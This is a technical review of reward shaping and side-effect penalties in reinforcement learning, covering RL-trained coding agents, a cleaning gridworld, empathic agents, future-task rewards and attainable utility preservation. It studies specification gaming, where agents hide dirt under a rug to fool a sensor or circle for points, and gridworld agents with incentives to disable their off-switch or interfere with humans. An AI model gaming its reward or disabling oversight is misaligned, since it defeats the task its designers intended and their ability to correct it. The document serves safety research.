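*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an attempt to use reinforcement learning to train a language model with 14 billion parameters to fix real software bugs. The training set had about 280 bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of issues from public code repositories. The model acted as an agent, issuing commands in a sealed container. In the first run, it received a reward of 1 if the repository's tests passed and 0 otherwise.

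The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Almost every attempt failed, so in most groups all the scores were zero and there was nothing to reinforce. Within 30 training steps, the model's choices had become almost deterministic and its outputs had shrunk to about four tokens.

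Verma then changed one setting at a time until training was stable, but the model still did not learn to fix bugs. Verma attributed this partly to the shaping, which gave partial credit for activity instead of progress on the bug. This fault is especially damaging in GRPO because, if every attempt in a group fails the tests, their scores differ only in partial credit, which then alone determines which behaviour the algorithm reinforces.

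The report cannot show how much harm the partial credit did. Verma concludes that a model of this size could not fix such bugs by learning from test results alone. If so, the model might have failed with a better bonus too. A fair comparison would use bugs that the model can sometimes fix and runs that differ only in the partial credit.

Other reports from the same year show that removing ad hoc terms can be just as harmful. The agents in *SWE-Master* (2026) also worked on software bugs. They received no reward when they ran out of time or space, even if they had made progress, and training collapsed. *SWE-Master* fixed this by automatically submitting the unfinished work, testing it, and adjusting the reward according to why the agent had stopped. The reward still depended on the tests, so agents could not earn it through activity alone.

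*FC-SWE* (2026) removed the penalties for malformed reasoning and invalid tool calls (badly formed requests to run a program) from its training reward. The success rate during training then fell from 76.6 percent at step 28 to 2.3 percent at step 31. This was one run under one reward scheme, but the fall was too large and sudden to look like ordinary noise.

The size of a penalty can matter as much as its presence. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a language model graded the agent's work and gave high scores to some runs full of failed tool calls. After training collapsed, the researchers began deducting 0.1 for each formatting error, but it collapsed again. They then ended each run at the first malformed call and gave it zero reward, after which training remained stable until at least step 270. The small deduction may have left many faulty runs with scores high enough to be reinforced.

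These language-model reports do not involve Q-values or DQN, so they provide little evidence about the size of such effects in DQN. They do show that a term without a proof that it preserves the optimal policy can keep training from failing, and can also misdirect it.

### A dirt sensor that the agent learned to fool

It is not always clear whether a bonus or the task reward is at fault. DeepMind (2020) describes an agent in the boat-racing game Coast Runners that circled to hit green blocks instead of finishing the race. DeepMind classes this as bad shaping, because the points for hitting blocks were meant to guide the boat along the track. But those points were also the game's score. If the score is the task reward, the task reward was wrong, and shaping that preserved its optimal policy would not have stopped the circling.

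Hilda Osei built a test of this second kind of failure in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A robot moves around a 5 by 5 grid with four dirty cells and one bin. It can vacuum up dirt, carry one unit at a time and empty it into the bin. It can also cover dirt with a rug.

The agent is meant to deliver dirt to the bin, and the true reward counts deliveries. The agent never receives that reward. It learns from a proxy reward, which is a sensor's count of the cells that look clean, including covered ones. The count excludes the bin, so it starts at 20 and can reach 24.

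Two hand-written policies confirmed that the sensor readings did not distinguish cleaning from hiding. Across 20 random layouts, a policy that covered all the dirt reached a reading of 24.0 with no deliveries, while a policy that delivered dirt instead of covering it reached 23.9, with an average of 3.6 deliveries in 40 steps.

Osei then trained a DQN for 500 episodes on one fixed layout. At each step, the agent's reward was the change in the sensor reading plus a potential-based shaping reward. The potential was −0.2 times the distance to the nearest dirt, or to the bin and then the next dirt if the agent was carrying dirt. The final policy reached a reading of 23 by covering two cells and delivered no dirt.

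A small example shows why. Suppose the agent stands on one of two remaining dirty cells. The other is three steps away, and the bin is four steps from the first and three from the second. Both cleaning and covering the first cell raise the reading by 1 immediately. If the agent covers it, it can walk straight to the second cell and cover that too. With γ = 0.95, the total is

1 + 0.95⁴ ≈ 1.81

If it vacuums the first cell, it must visit the bin before it can vacuum again, and the total is

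1 + 0.95⁹ ≈ 1.63

Covering is better by 0.18. Potential-based shaping does not change this difference, because it preserves the optimal policy even when that policy is flawed.

Shaping may even have helped the agent find the exploit sooner. The agent has farther to travel after vacuuming than after covering, so the potential drops more. In the example, the immediate shaped reward is 1 − 0.95 × 0.2 × 7 = −0.33 for vacuuming and 1 − 0.95 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.43 for covering. Later shaping rewards offset this difference, but an agent early in training has not yet learned about them.

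### A penalty that measures the gap exactly

To stop the exploit, Osei subtracted 2 from the training reward each time the agent covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt at the last step. The agent trained for 800 episodes with this penalty and also learned from demonstrations of cleaning without the exploit. Its final policy covered no dirt and made two of four possible deliveries.

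The cost has an exact relationship to the other two quantities. Over any episode,

rise in the sensor reading = deliveries + cost

The proof considers what can happen to each unit of dirt.

| Outcome for one unit of dirt | Rise in reading | Deliveries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Delivered to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Still carried at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Never touched | 0 | 0 | 0 |

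The first number in each row is the sum of the other two, so the same is true of the totals. If the cost is at most K in every episode, the number of deliveries is therefore at least the rise in the reading minus K. Osei did not test such a limit, but part of it would be easy to impose. The agent can carry only one unit, so removing the "cover" action would keep the cost to at most 1 without any penalty to tune.

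The bound doesn't guarantee that the agent cleans anything. An agent that never moves has no cost, no rise in the reading and no deliveries, so it satisfies the bound. The proof also assumes, as Osei acknowledges, that each unit of dirt has exactly one of these outcomes. It might not hold for a task where one action can both help and harm the true objective.

### How much the cleaning result establishes

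The reported results for the two agents are:

| Final policy | Sensor reward only | Penalty and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| Deliveries | 0 | 2 |
| Cells covered | 2 | 0 |
| Rise in reading used to check the identity | 2 | 3 |
| Cost | 2 | 1 |

The first column is inconsistent because a reading that starts at 20 and ends at 23 has risen by 3, not 2. Either the final reading was 22, or the agent was carrying a third unit of dirt and its cost was 3. In both cases, the identity holds and the agent delivered nothing.

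The second column conflicts with Osei's claim in the text that the final policy neither covers nor abandons dirt. This agent covered nothing but still had a cost of 1, so it must have ended the episode carrying dirt. It delivered two units, kept one and left one untouched.

Keeping that unit was a mistake even under the agent's own training reward. If the agent had time to reach the bin, delivering the dirt would have avoided the penalty. If it did not, at most eight steps remained, and the discounted penalty of at least 1.33 outweighed the reward of 1 for picking up the dirt. The DQN had therefore not found the optimal policy for its new reward, possibly because the network's input did not include the time, although the penalty for carrying dirt applied only at step 40.

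Because of that penalty, reaching the time limit at step 40 is a true ending, so the shaping potential should be zero there. Osei does not mention setting it to zero. If it wasn't zero, an agent that ended the episode far from the remaining dirt could lose up to 1.6, more than it gains by cleaning a cell. This could distort the last few moves, but it would not explain the covering, which the sensor reward favours even without shaping.

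More seriously, the two agents differed in several ways at once. The agent with the penalty trained for 300 more episodes, and demonstrations made up half of each of its training batches. The baseline probably had no demonstrations, since Osei introduces them as part of the fix and says the baseline learned only from the shaped sensor reward. But the table of settings, which is supposed to cover both agents except where noted, lists no such difference.

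The demonstrations appear to have been essential to the fix. An earlier version kept them in the ordinary replay buffer, where newer experience eventually overwrote them, and the agent's true performance then fell back towards the baseline. With the listed buffer size and full-length episodes, the demonstrations would have been gone after about 250 episodes. The penalty still applied, so it was not enough on its own to keep the agent delivering dirt.

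Training with the penalty alone and with the demonstrations alone would help separate the causes. Both would need 800 episodes and several random starting points. The existing comparison uses one layout and one final rollout per agent, so it cannot show how often either outcome would recur. The baseline result's main strength is that it agrees with the arithmetic, which shows that covering was the better policy for the reward the DQN received.

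The fix also required knowledge that a designer may not have, because the penalty worked by supplying information that the sensor lacked. Osei presents the experiment as a model of situations where the true objective is unavailable for training. But the identity means that anyone who can measure both the sensor reading and the cost can subtract the cost from the reading to get the number of deliveries. If the penalty had subtracted the cost once instead of twice, the undiscounted task reward over an episode would have been exactly the number of deliveries.

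To write the penalty, the designer had to know that the robot could hide dirt under a rug or keep carrying it, and had to be able to detect both. A robot that hid dirt from the sensor in a third way, such as pushing it behind furniture, would receive no penalty. General penalties on side effects are meant to avoid the need for such a list.

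## Experiments with terms for other agents' welfare and for side effects

Some general terms for avoiding harm use estimates of how well other agents will do. Others measure how much the agent's actions change what it could achieve later. Since these terms are meant to change the optimal policy, most of the experiments count harms as well as task reward.

### Trading places with another agent

Empathic DQN, by Bussmann and colleagues, adds a second network, Q_emp, to an ordinary DQN, Q. As described earlier, its target combines the agent's own value with the value it would expect after swapping places with another agent:

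y_emp = β [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) ] + (1 − β) γ maxₐ′ Q(s̃′, a′; θ⁻)

Here s̃′ is the swapped state and β is the selfishness weight, earlier called w. The second maximum stands in for the other agent's value. The agent chooses the action with the highest Q_emp.

The first test used the room with the robot and the cat. In a collision, whichever of them was above or to the right harms the other. An episode ends when the cat disables the robot or after 500 steps. The robot learns low values for standing just below the cat. The swapped state exchanges their positions, so these low values also discourage the robot from moving just above the cat.

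Robots with lower β harmed the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps because the cat remained a danger. The less selfish robots eventually learned to survive without harming the cat. An ordinary DQN with a hand-coded penalty of −100 for harming the cat also caused less harm. So the test does not show that empathy is needed when the designer can name and detect the harm, as in the cleaning gridworld. Empathy would have an advantage over a penalty for harms the designer did not think of, provided the robot has suffered them itself.

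In the second test, a robot and a randomly moving human collected from the same nine batteries. Each one's first battery was worth 1, the second 0.9, and so on. A robot that takes all nine gets 5.4 and leaves the human nothing, while a split of five and four is worth 4.0 and 3.4, or 7.4 in total. Bussmann and colleagues measured equality as twice the smaller total divided by the sum, which is 0 for the first outcome and about 0.92 for the second. Equality was highest at β = 0.5. With β = 1 the robot took many batteries, and with β = 0.25 it took fewer than the human.

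Both results are averages over five runs, and the tests suit the method. The human values batteries exactly as the robot does, so the surrogate has the right scale. Hand-written code also builds the swapped state, even when the robot cannot see the cat. However, the maximum in the surrogate assumes that the other agent acts as well as the robot would, while the cat walks at random and is therefore in more danger than the surrogate estimates.

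Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that some rewards should not transfer to other agents. A robot might earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, but doing the same would be bad for a cat. They suggest learning which rewards apply to which agents, or letting the other agent signal when something has hurt it.

### A mismatch in the Empathic DQN target

The pseudocode has a further consequence, which is derived here and is not a published finding. Both maxima in the target use the selfish network Q. With exact values, Q_emp therefore satisfies

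Q_emp(s, a) = β Q∗(s, a) + (1 − β) γ E[ maxₐ′ Q∗(s̃′, a′) ]

The first term is calculated as if the agent will act selfishly from the next step onward. But at the next step the agent will again choose by Q_emp, so it may not take the selfish action whose value the term includes.

Suppose β = 0.5, γ = 1, and the other agent's surrogate value is 0 except where stated. The agent can go "direct", which gives a reward of 6 and ends the task, or take a "detour", which gives no reward at first and leads to a choice between two options. The first option gives a reward of 10 but leaves the other agent with a surrogate value of −20. The second gives a reward of 2 and does not harm the other agent.

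| Action | Agent's selfish value | Other agent's surrogate value | Q_emp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Detour | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| After the detour, take 10 | 10 | −20 | −5 |
| After the detour, take 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The agent takes the detour because of the reward of 10, then declines that reward because taking it would harm the other agent, and ends up with 2. The direct route would have given it 6 and left the other agent no worse off.

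The error resembles the one that makes summed Q-functions misleading, since the estimate includes a reward that the agent never collects under its own policy. A similar remedy applies: if the target used the empathic value of the next state, the detour would be worth 1 and the agent would take the direct route. In the two gridworlds the robot can usually change course with little loss of reward, so the experiments would not show this problem clearly.

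### Learning what the other agent wants

Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, object to the assumption that the other agent has the same goals. Their agent watches the other agent and infers its reward function, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. It then learns from a combined reward:

R_symp = β R + (1 − β) R_other

The target for this reward bootstraps from the sympathetic Q-function, so it avoids the mismatch in the detour example. The weight β rises when an action would leave the other agent much better off than the learning agent, and falls when the action would leave the other agent much worse off. The parameter c controls how sharply β responds.

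The main test was Pacman, with the ghost as the other agent. Pacman gets 50 points for harming the ghost and loses 500 when the ghost kills it. The sympathetic Pacman harmed the ghost less often than a selfish one and won more games. Senadeera and colleagues suggest that always avoiding the ghost is a simpler policy to learn. In a second test, the learning agent could open a door that blocked the other agent's way, but lost 1 point for doing so. A selfish agent gained nothing by opening it, while the sympathetic agent often opened it and still completed its own task. Raising c made the agent open the door more often but complete its own task less often.

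The inferred rewards were less convincing than the behaviour. In the smallest maze, the ghost's inferred reward was −290 for being harmed, but also −257 for a step in which nothing else happened. Such a large penalty per step gives Pacman another reason to change how it plays, so sympathy may not explain all of the result. With c = 1, the average β for actions that got Pacman killed was 0.86, but β could not exceed 0.73 if the next state were predicted exactly. This suggests that the agent's model of the game was inaccurate in those situations.

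*EMOTE* (Senadeera, George and colleagues, 2024) returns to using the learning agent's own values but replaces the hand-built swap with a network. The network is trained to change the other agent's observation as little as possible while making the learning agent's preferred action match the action the other agent took. For example, if the other agent heads for yellow pellets, the network can recolour them to look like the learning agent's own pellets. The learning agent's Q-values for the altered observation then serve as estimates of the other agent's values, on a comparable scale.

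The table gives results from two games, one in which the agents could harm each other and one in which the learning agent could open a door. All the agents used DQN.

| Method | Rate of harming the other agent | Win rate in the same game | Rate of opening the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish DQN | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Sympathy method from 2022 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| *EMOTE*, image version | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
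| Hand-coded substitution | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The reported uncertainties are mostly between 0.07 and 0.15, so the reduction in harm is clearer than the differences in win rate. The hand-coded substitution caused the least harm, which suggests that the learned network was imperfect. *EMOTE* also needs the two agents to have analogous goals. For example, an agent that collects objects has no experience that corresponds to the goals of an agent whose goal is to explore.

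*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to rewards instead of Q-values. Each agent observes the others' transitions but not their rewards, so it learns a model of its own reward and applies it to those transitions to estimate their rewards. The estimate is most direct when all agents share one reward function and each observation is centered on the agent that makes it. Because the method predicts rewards, it doesn't need to assume that the other agents will act as the learner would, but it still assumes that they have similar preferences.

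Even when an agent estimates another's welfare accurately, its designer must still choose how much weight to give that welfare. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) studied repeated interactions between agents that used active inference rather than Q-learning and each gave a fixed weight to the other's welfare. In a stress test, the empathic agent cooperated in 97 to 100 percent of rounds whatever its partner did, so less empathic partners could exploit it. Empathic DQN also uses a fixed weight, but neither of its tests included another agent that could learn to exploit it.

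### Rewarding the agent for what it leaves behind

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, add other agents' expected returns directly to the reward. The learning agent acts first, and the others use the same environment after it has finished. Its reward on a final step that ends in s′ is

α₁r₁ + γα₂ Σ_V P(V) V(s′)

On all other steps it is α₁r₁, where r₁ is the task reward. Each V is a possible value function for whoever comes next, and P(V) is its probability. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set the weights.

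With α₁ = 1, the added term is the same as shaping with a potential that is zero until the end and nonzero at end states. The nonzero final potential changes the optimal policy, which is the purpose of this term but was considered a mistake in the earlier proofs.

The first experiments used a kitchen where agents lost 1 point for every action. The comparison method was modelled on the future-task rewards described below and used the learning agent's own future values instead of the next agent's. Each table entry gives the extra steps for the learning agent, then for the next agent.

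| Scenario | No added term | Learning agent's own future values | Next agent's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the fridge after making a salad | 0, task impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Clean up after using peanuts | 0, task impossible | 1, task impossible | 2, 0 |
| Put back the salt | 0, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Preheat the oven for cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

The two methods behave differently in the peanut and salt scenarios. In the peanut scenario, the next agent has an allergy, so the kitchen must be disinfected, not just wiped clean. In the salt scenario, the learning agent is tall and may put the salt on a shelf that is convenient for it but not for the shorter agent that comes next. In the cookie scenario, both added terms lead the agent to help, not just to avoid harm.

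A designer who wants only to prevent harm can cap V(s′) at V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent then gains nothing by making others better off than they were at the start. The designer can instead use the lowest V(s′) among the possible value functions, which protects whoever would do worst. In a test, six agents all wanted to play with the same doll. With the average V(s′), the first agent left the doll near the majority. With the lowest V(s′), it placed the doll to shorten the longest walk, and with the cap, it left the doll where it was.

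The weights affect the agent's behaviour as much as the formula does. In a workshop where agents need the same key, an agent with α₂ = 0 leaves with the key, and the next agent cannot work. With a small positive α₂, the agent returns the key. With a large α₂, it also carries materials for the next agent, but loses more reward than the next agent gains, so their average reward falls. This is expected, because an agent with α₁ = α₂ = 1 and no discounting already maximises the sum of the two returns.

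An earlier version by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), also titled *Be Considerate*, includes a test in which both agents are in the workshop at once. At each step, the learning agent receives its own reward plus α₂ times the other agent's.

| α₂ | Learning agent's return | Other agent's return | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
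| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key loses the learning agent 1 point and spares the other agent a loss of 90, so any α₂ above 1/90 is enough to make the learning agent return it. When α₂ is above 1, the learning agent lets the other agent use the key first, which only moves 8 points from the learning agent to the other. In this task, the designer could therefore prevent nearly all the harm with almost any moderate weight.

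Because the method adds the extra term only at the end, the agent may put off finishing or never finish if others' values are negative. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if every step has a negative task reward, there is no discounting and the agent can finish. The robot that earns a point for every step it operates would not meet these conditions.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues used tabular learners and, in most tests, gave them the other agents' exact value functions. They offer no method for obtaining realistic value functions and warn that wrong ones could cause harm. Agents' rewards may also differ in scale, so equal coefficients may not give each agent's welfare the same weight.

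### Future tasks and the incentive to interfere

Other methods do not model anyone else. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reason that side effects matter because someone may want the agent to do something else afterwards. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer put flowers in it. They therefore reward the agent for keeping possible future tasks within reach:

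r_aux(s) = λ D(s) Σᵢ pᵢ Vᵢ(s)

Task i is to reach a particular goal state, and pᵢ is the probability of that task, which is the same for every goal state in the experiments. Vᵢ(s) is the average of γ raised to the number of steps needed to reach the goal from s, so it is 1 at the goal and 0 if the goal is unreachable. D(s) is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before that, and λ is the weight.

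In a world that changes by itself, this reward gives the agent an unwanted incentive to prevent some changes. For example, if a human is about to eat some food, every future task that involves the food will soon become impossible. The agent can keep those tasks possible by taking the food away. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, meaning that the agent departs from the default course of action for a reason other than the current task.

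Their smallest example has two states. By default, the agent moves from x₀ to x₁ and cannot return, but it can choose to stay in x₀. With no task reward, staying earns more auxiliary reward whenever p₀ > (1 − γ)p₁. With γ = 0.99, the agent therefore interferes by staying in x₀ unless a future task at x₁ is at least 100 times as likely as one at x₀.

The remedy is a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The program keeps track of the state s′ that the baseline would have reached by now, and imagines a second agent starting the future task from there. The agent gets credit for the task only when both have reached the goal, so Vᵢ(s) becomes the average of

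γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))

where Nᵢ is the number of steps to the goal. If the human would have eaten the food by default, the second agent can never complete a task that needs it, and saving the food earns nothing.

When nothing is random, a short proof shows that this removes the incentive to interfere. The larger of the two numbers of steps is never below the baseline's number, so no policy can earn more auxiliary reward than the baseline. The proof fails when outcomes are random. For example, if a human entering a room knocks over a vase 10 percent of the time, the agent should not interfere in those cases and should not break the vase itself in the others. To do this, it must know what would have happened on that particular occasion. Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to provide that information outside a simulator.

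The experiments used grids. In the sushi task, a dish moves along a belt towards a human, and the agent interferes if it takes the dish off. In the other tasks, the agent can break a vase, push a box into a corner, or trap two or three boxes while collecting coins. The comparison method gives the agent a reversibility reward for being able to return to the starting state. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode.

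| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact values | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

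The reversibility reward fails when the task itself cannot be undone. Collecting a coin already makes the starting state unreachable, so the agent loses no further reward by trapping the boxes. A future-task reward still falls more for a large loss of future options than for a small one.

The exact agents used 10 runs and ran out of memory on the task with three boxes. The network, which estimates the value of reaching any goal from any state, used 50 runs and prevented about two thirds of the side effects in that task. Small errors in its estimates were enough to cause some harm, although the exact version of the same reward had eliminated harm in the smaller tasks.

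In the sushi task, the agent takes the dish because it could use the dish itself, although the human wants to eat it. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that future-task rewards and attainable utility preservation both protect the agent's own options, which can leave out what the human wants. A baseline stops the agent from taking the dish but gives it no information about whether the human is allergic to the food.

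### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise changes in the agent's ability to earn other rewards. The method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and learns a Q-function Qᵢ for each. The training reward is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

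where ∅ means doing nothing. For example, suppose one auxiliary function pays 1 for every step that begins with a vase intact, and γ = 0.9. Doing nothing is worth 10 and breaking the vase is worth 1, so breaking it adds 9 to the sum in the numerator. Walking around it adds nothing.

The auxiliary functions in the experiments assigned random numbers to states, and none described the side effect. In a task where the agent could wedge a crate in a corner, five random functions were enough to prevent it. Turner and colleagues infer that an action that ruins one goal usually ruins many, so protecting arbitrary goals tends to protect the intended one.

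The penalty counts both increases and decreases in the agent's ability to earn rewards, because a penalty on decreases alone would permit the agent to disable its off switch. If doing nothing would lead to someone switching the agent off, disabling the switch increases the agent's ability to earn almost any reward.

Turner and colleagues tested seven versions on five small grids. In the first three grids, respectively, the agent could wedge the crate, bump into a human, or disable its off-switch. The fourth rewarded the agent for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt and tested whether it then put the vase back. In the fifth, the agent could interfere by blocking a pallet on its way to a human.

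| Version | Crate | Human | Off-switch | Vase on belt | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP with tabular Q-learning | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
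| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Relative reachability is an earlier method that penalises the agent for making states harder to reach. The planning agents had a perfect model and looked nine steps ahead. The tabular Q-learner, the version closest to a DQN, failed the off-switch test.

That failure comes from comparing actions over a single step. The agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, so if it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step. With an auxiliary reward of 1 per step while the agent is on, the Q-values of disabling the switch now and of doing nothing therefore differ by only 1, while both are about 250 at the experiment's γ of 0.996. Planning solves this by comparing what happens if the agent keeps doing nothing after each action.

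### Which baseline to use

The failures in the table also show that the choice of baseline can create new bad behaviour. A starting-state baseline penalises the agent for changes it did not cause, so the agent blocked the pallet to keep the state from changing. The version of *Be Considerate* that uses this baseline could have the same problem in an environment that changes on its own.

Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted avoids this, but it made the agent undo its own success. The agent saved the vase, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase had broken in the baseline world and the agent would have kept being penalized for the difference. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, which they call the stepwise inaction baseline.

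Krakovna and colleagues argue against the stepwise baseline with another example. An agent opens the door of a house to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Opening the door incurs a penalty for the predicted damage, whether or not the agent closes it afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. Under a baseline that runs from the start of the episode, the vase stays intact, so the agent does have an incentive to close the door.

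Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo something the agent did, and only the intended objective distinguishes them. Krakovna and colleagues recommend starting the baseline at the beginning of the episode and rewarding the agent in every state where the vase is safe, not just for the act of saving it. This solves the belt example, but the designer must specify the purpose of the task correctly.

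Recent papers penalize side effects and harm in different ways. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP's comparison with a baseline action and keeps the penalty on changes in both directions. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines a side-effect penalty with a term for empathy. It uses the stepwise baseline but averages only the negative changes, the choice that failed the off-switch test. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weighted rate of harm from the outcome, where harm is measured against a reference action. The designer can fix that action in advance or take it from an existing policy. If the existing policy is harmful, an agent that does equally badly would incur no penalty.

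### Larger tests in SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earns rewards for building grey patterns or removing red ones. Green patterns don't affect the reward, and the side-effect score measures how much the final arrangement of green cells differs from what it would have been without the agent.

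SafeLife has billions of states, too many to assign each one a random reward. Turner and colleagues instead trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input, to reduce each screen to one number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward. The agent learned a Q-function for it during the first 1.1 million steps and then trained with the penalty, using PPO. The penalty had no scaling factor, and λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

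The table compares AUP with PPO trained on the task reward alone.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's task reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

An agent that is optimal for the penalised reward cannot earn more task reward than one that is optimal for the task. The higher rewards must therefore come from better learning. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may work partly as shaping, but they did not test this. AUP is not potential-based, so even if it helps learning, it is not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

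A simpler penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its initial state, led to fewer side effects than AUP in two of the four tasks. But agents trained with it usually earned less reward, and often earned none when yellow cells appeared at random. AUP handles that case better because it compares the agent's action with inaction at the same moment, so changes that would happen anyway largely cancel out.

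The study tested a DQN only without a penalty. It learned more slowly than PPO, eventually beat AUP on reward in the first task, and did very badly in the last task. The results therefore do not show how AUP would work inside a DQN, where errors in the auxiliary Q-values would add to the errors in the main network.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In a separate set of runs on the first task, AUP with the same settings had just over half the side effects of PPO, rather than 28 percent. Results varied with the randomly generated levels, and Turner and colleagues mostly tested agents on their training levels. Four or eight auxiliary rewards gave worse results than one, the opposite of what Turner and colleagues had found on small grids. A random compression of the screen worked about as well as the autoencoder in the last task but barely reduced side effects in some other tasks.

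### How heavily to weight the added term

All these methods need a weight that sets how much task reward the agent should give up to avoid a certain amount of harm. In an example from *Be Considerate*, an agent can walk through a garden, which takes 20 points from the garden's owner, or give up 50 points to build a fence that keeps everyone out. With a weight of 1 on the owner's reward, the agent walks around the garden but does not build the fence. With a weight of 10, one later trespass would count as a loss of 200 points, so the agent builds the fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer route too.

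For AUP on small grids with a goal reward of 1, an agent with λ above 1 never finishes. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the scaled penalty is exactly λ and finishing is worth 1 − λ. In SafeLife, the agent became more cautious at a final λ of 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values. If λ rises too quickly during training, the agent may also choose inaction before it has learned to do the task without side effects.

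Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the highest one that still allowed full task reward, or 90 percent of it for the network version. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes effective. Both procedures need only the task reward, so designers can use them when they cannot measure harm. But the strongest penalty that the task allows may still be too weak. Both procedures also require trying several agents, and one that starts with a weak penalty could cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

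Some recent work replaces the weight with a strict order of priority. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several safety objectives, including access to the off-switch, above the task, and includes a version of AUP for agents that are uncertain about the state. The agent maximises task reward only among the policies that do best on the higher-ranked objectives, so no amount of task reward can make up for doing worse on them.

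A large enough weight can have the same effect when every violation adds at least h to the penalty and task returns never differ by more than M. Any weight above M/h then makes the agent avoid violations whenever it can. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* also analyses when a penalty is sufficient. It contrasts strict priority for safety with an earlier method that puts the task first and then reduces side effects without losing more than a set amount of task performance.

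Strict priority suits a requirement that the agent can meet completely, such as leaving the off-switch alone, better than it suits a general measure of impact. Doing nothing has an AUP penalty of zero, and almost any useful action has a small positive one, so an agent that minimised this penalty before considering the task would hardly act at all. The designer would have to allow some impact, and choosing how much is as difficult as choosing λ.
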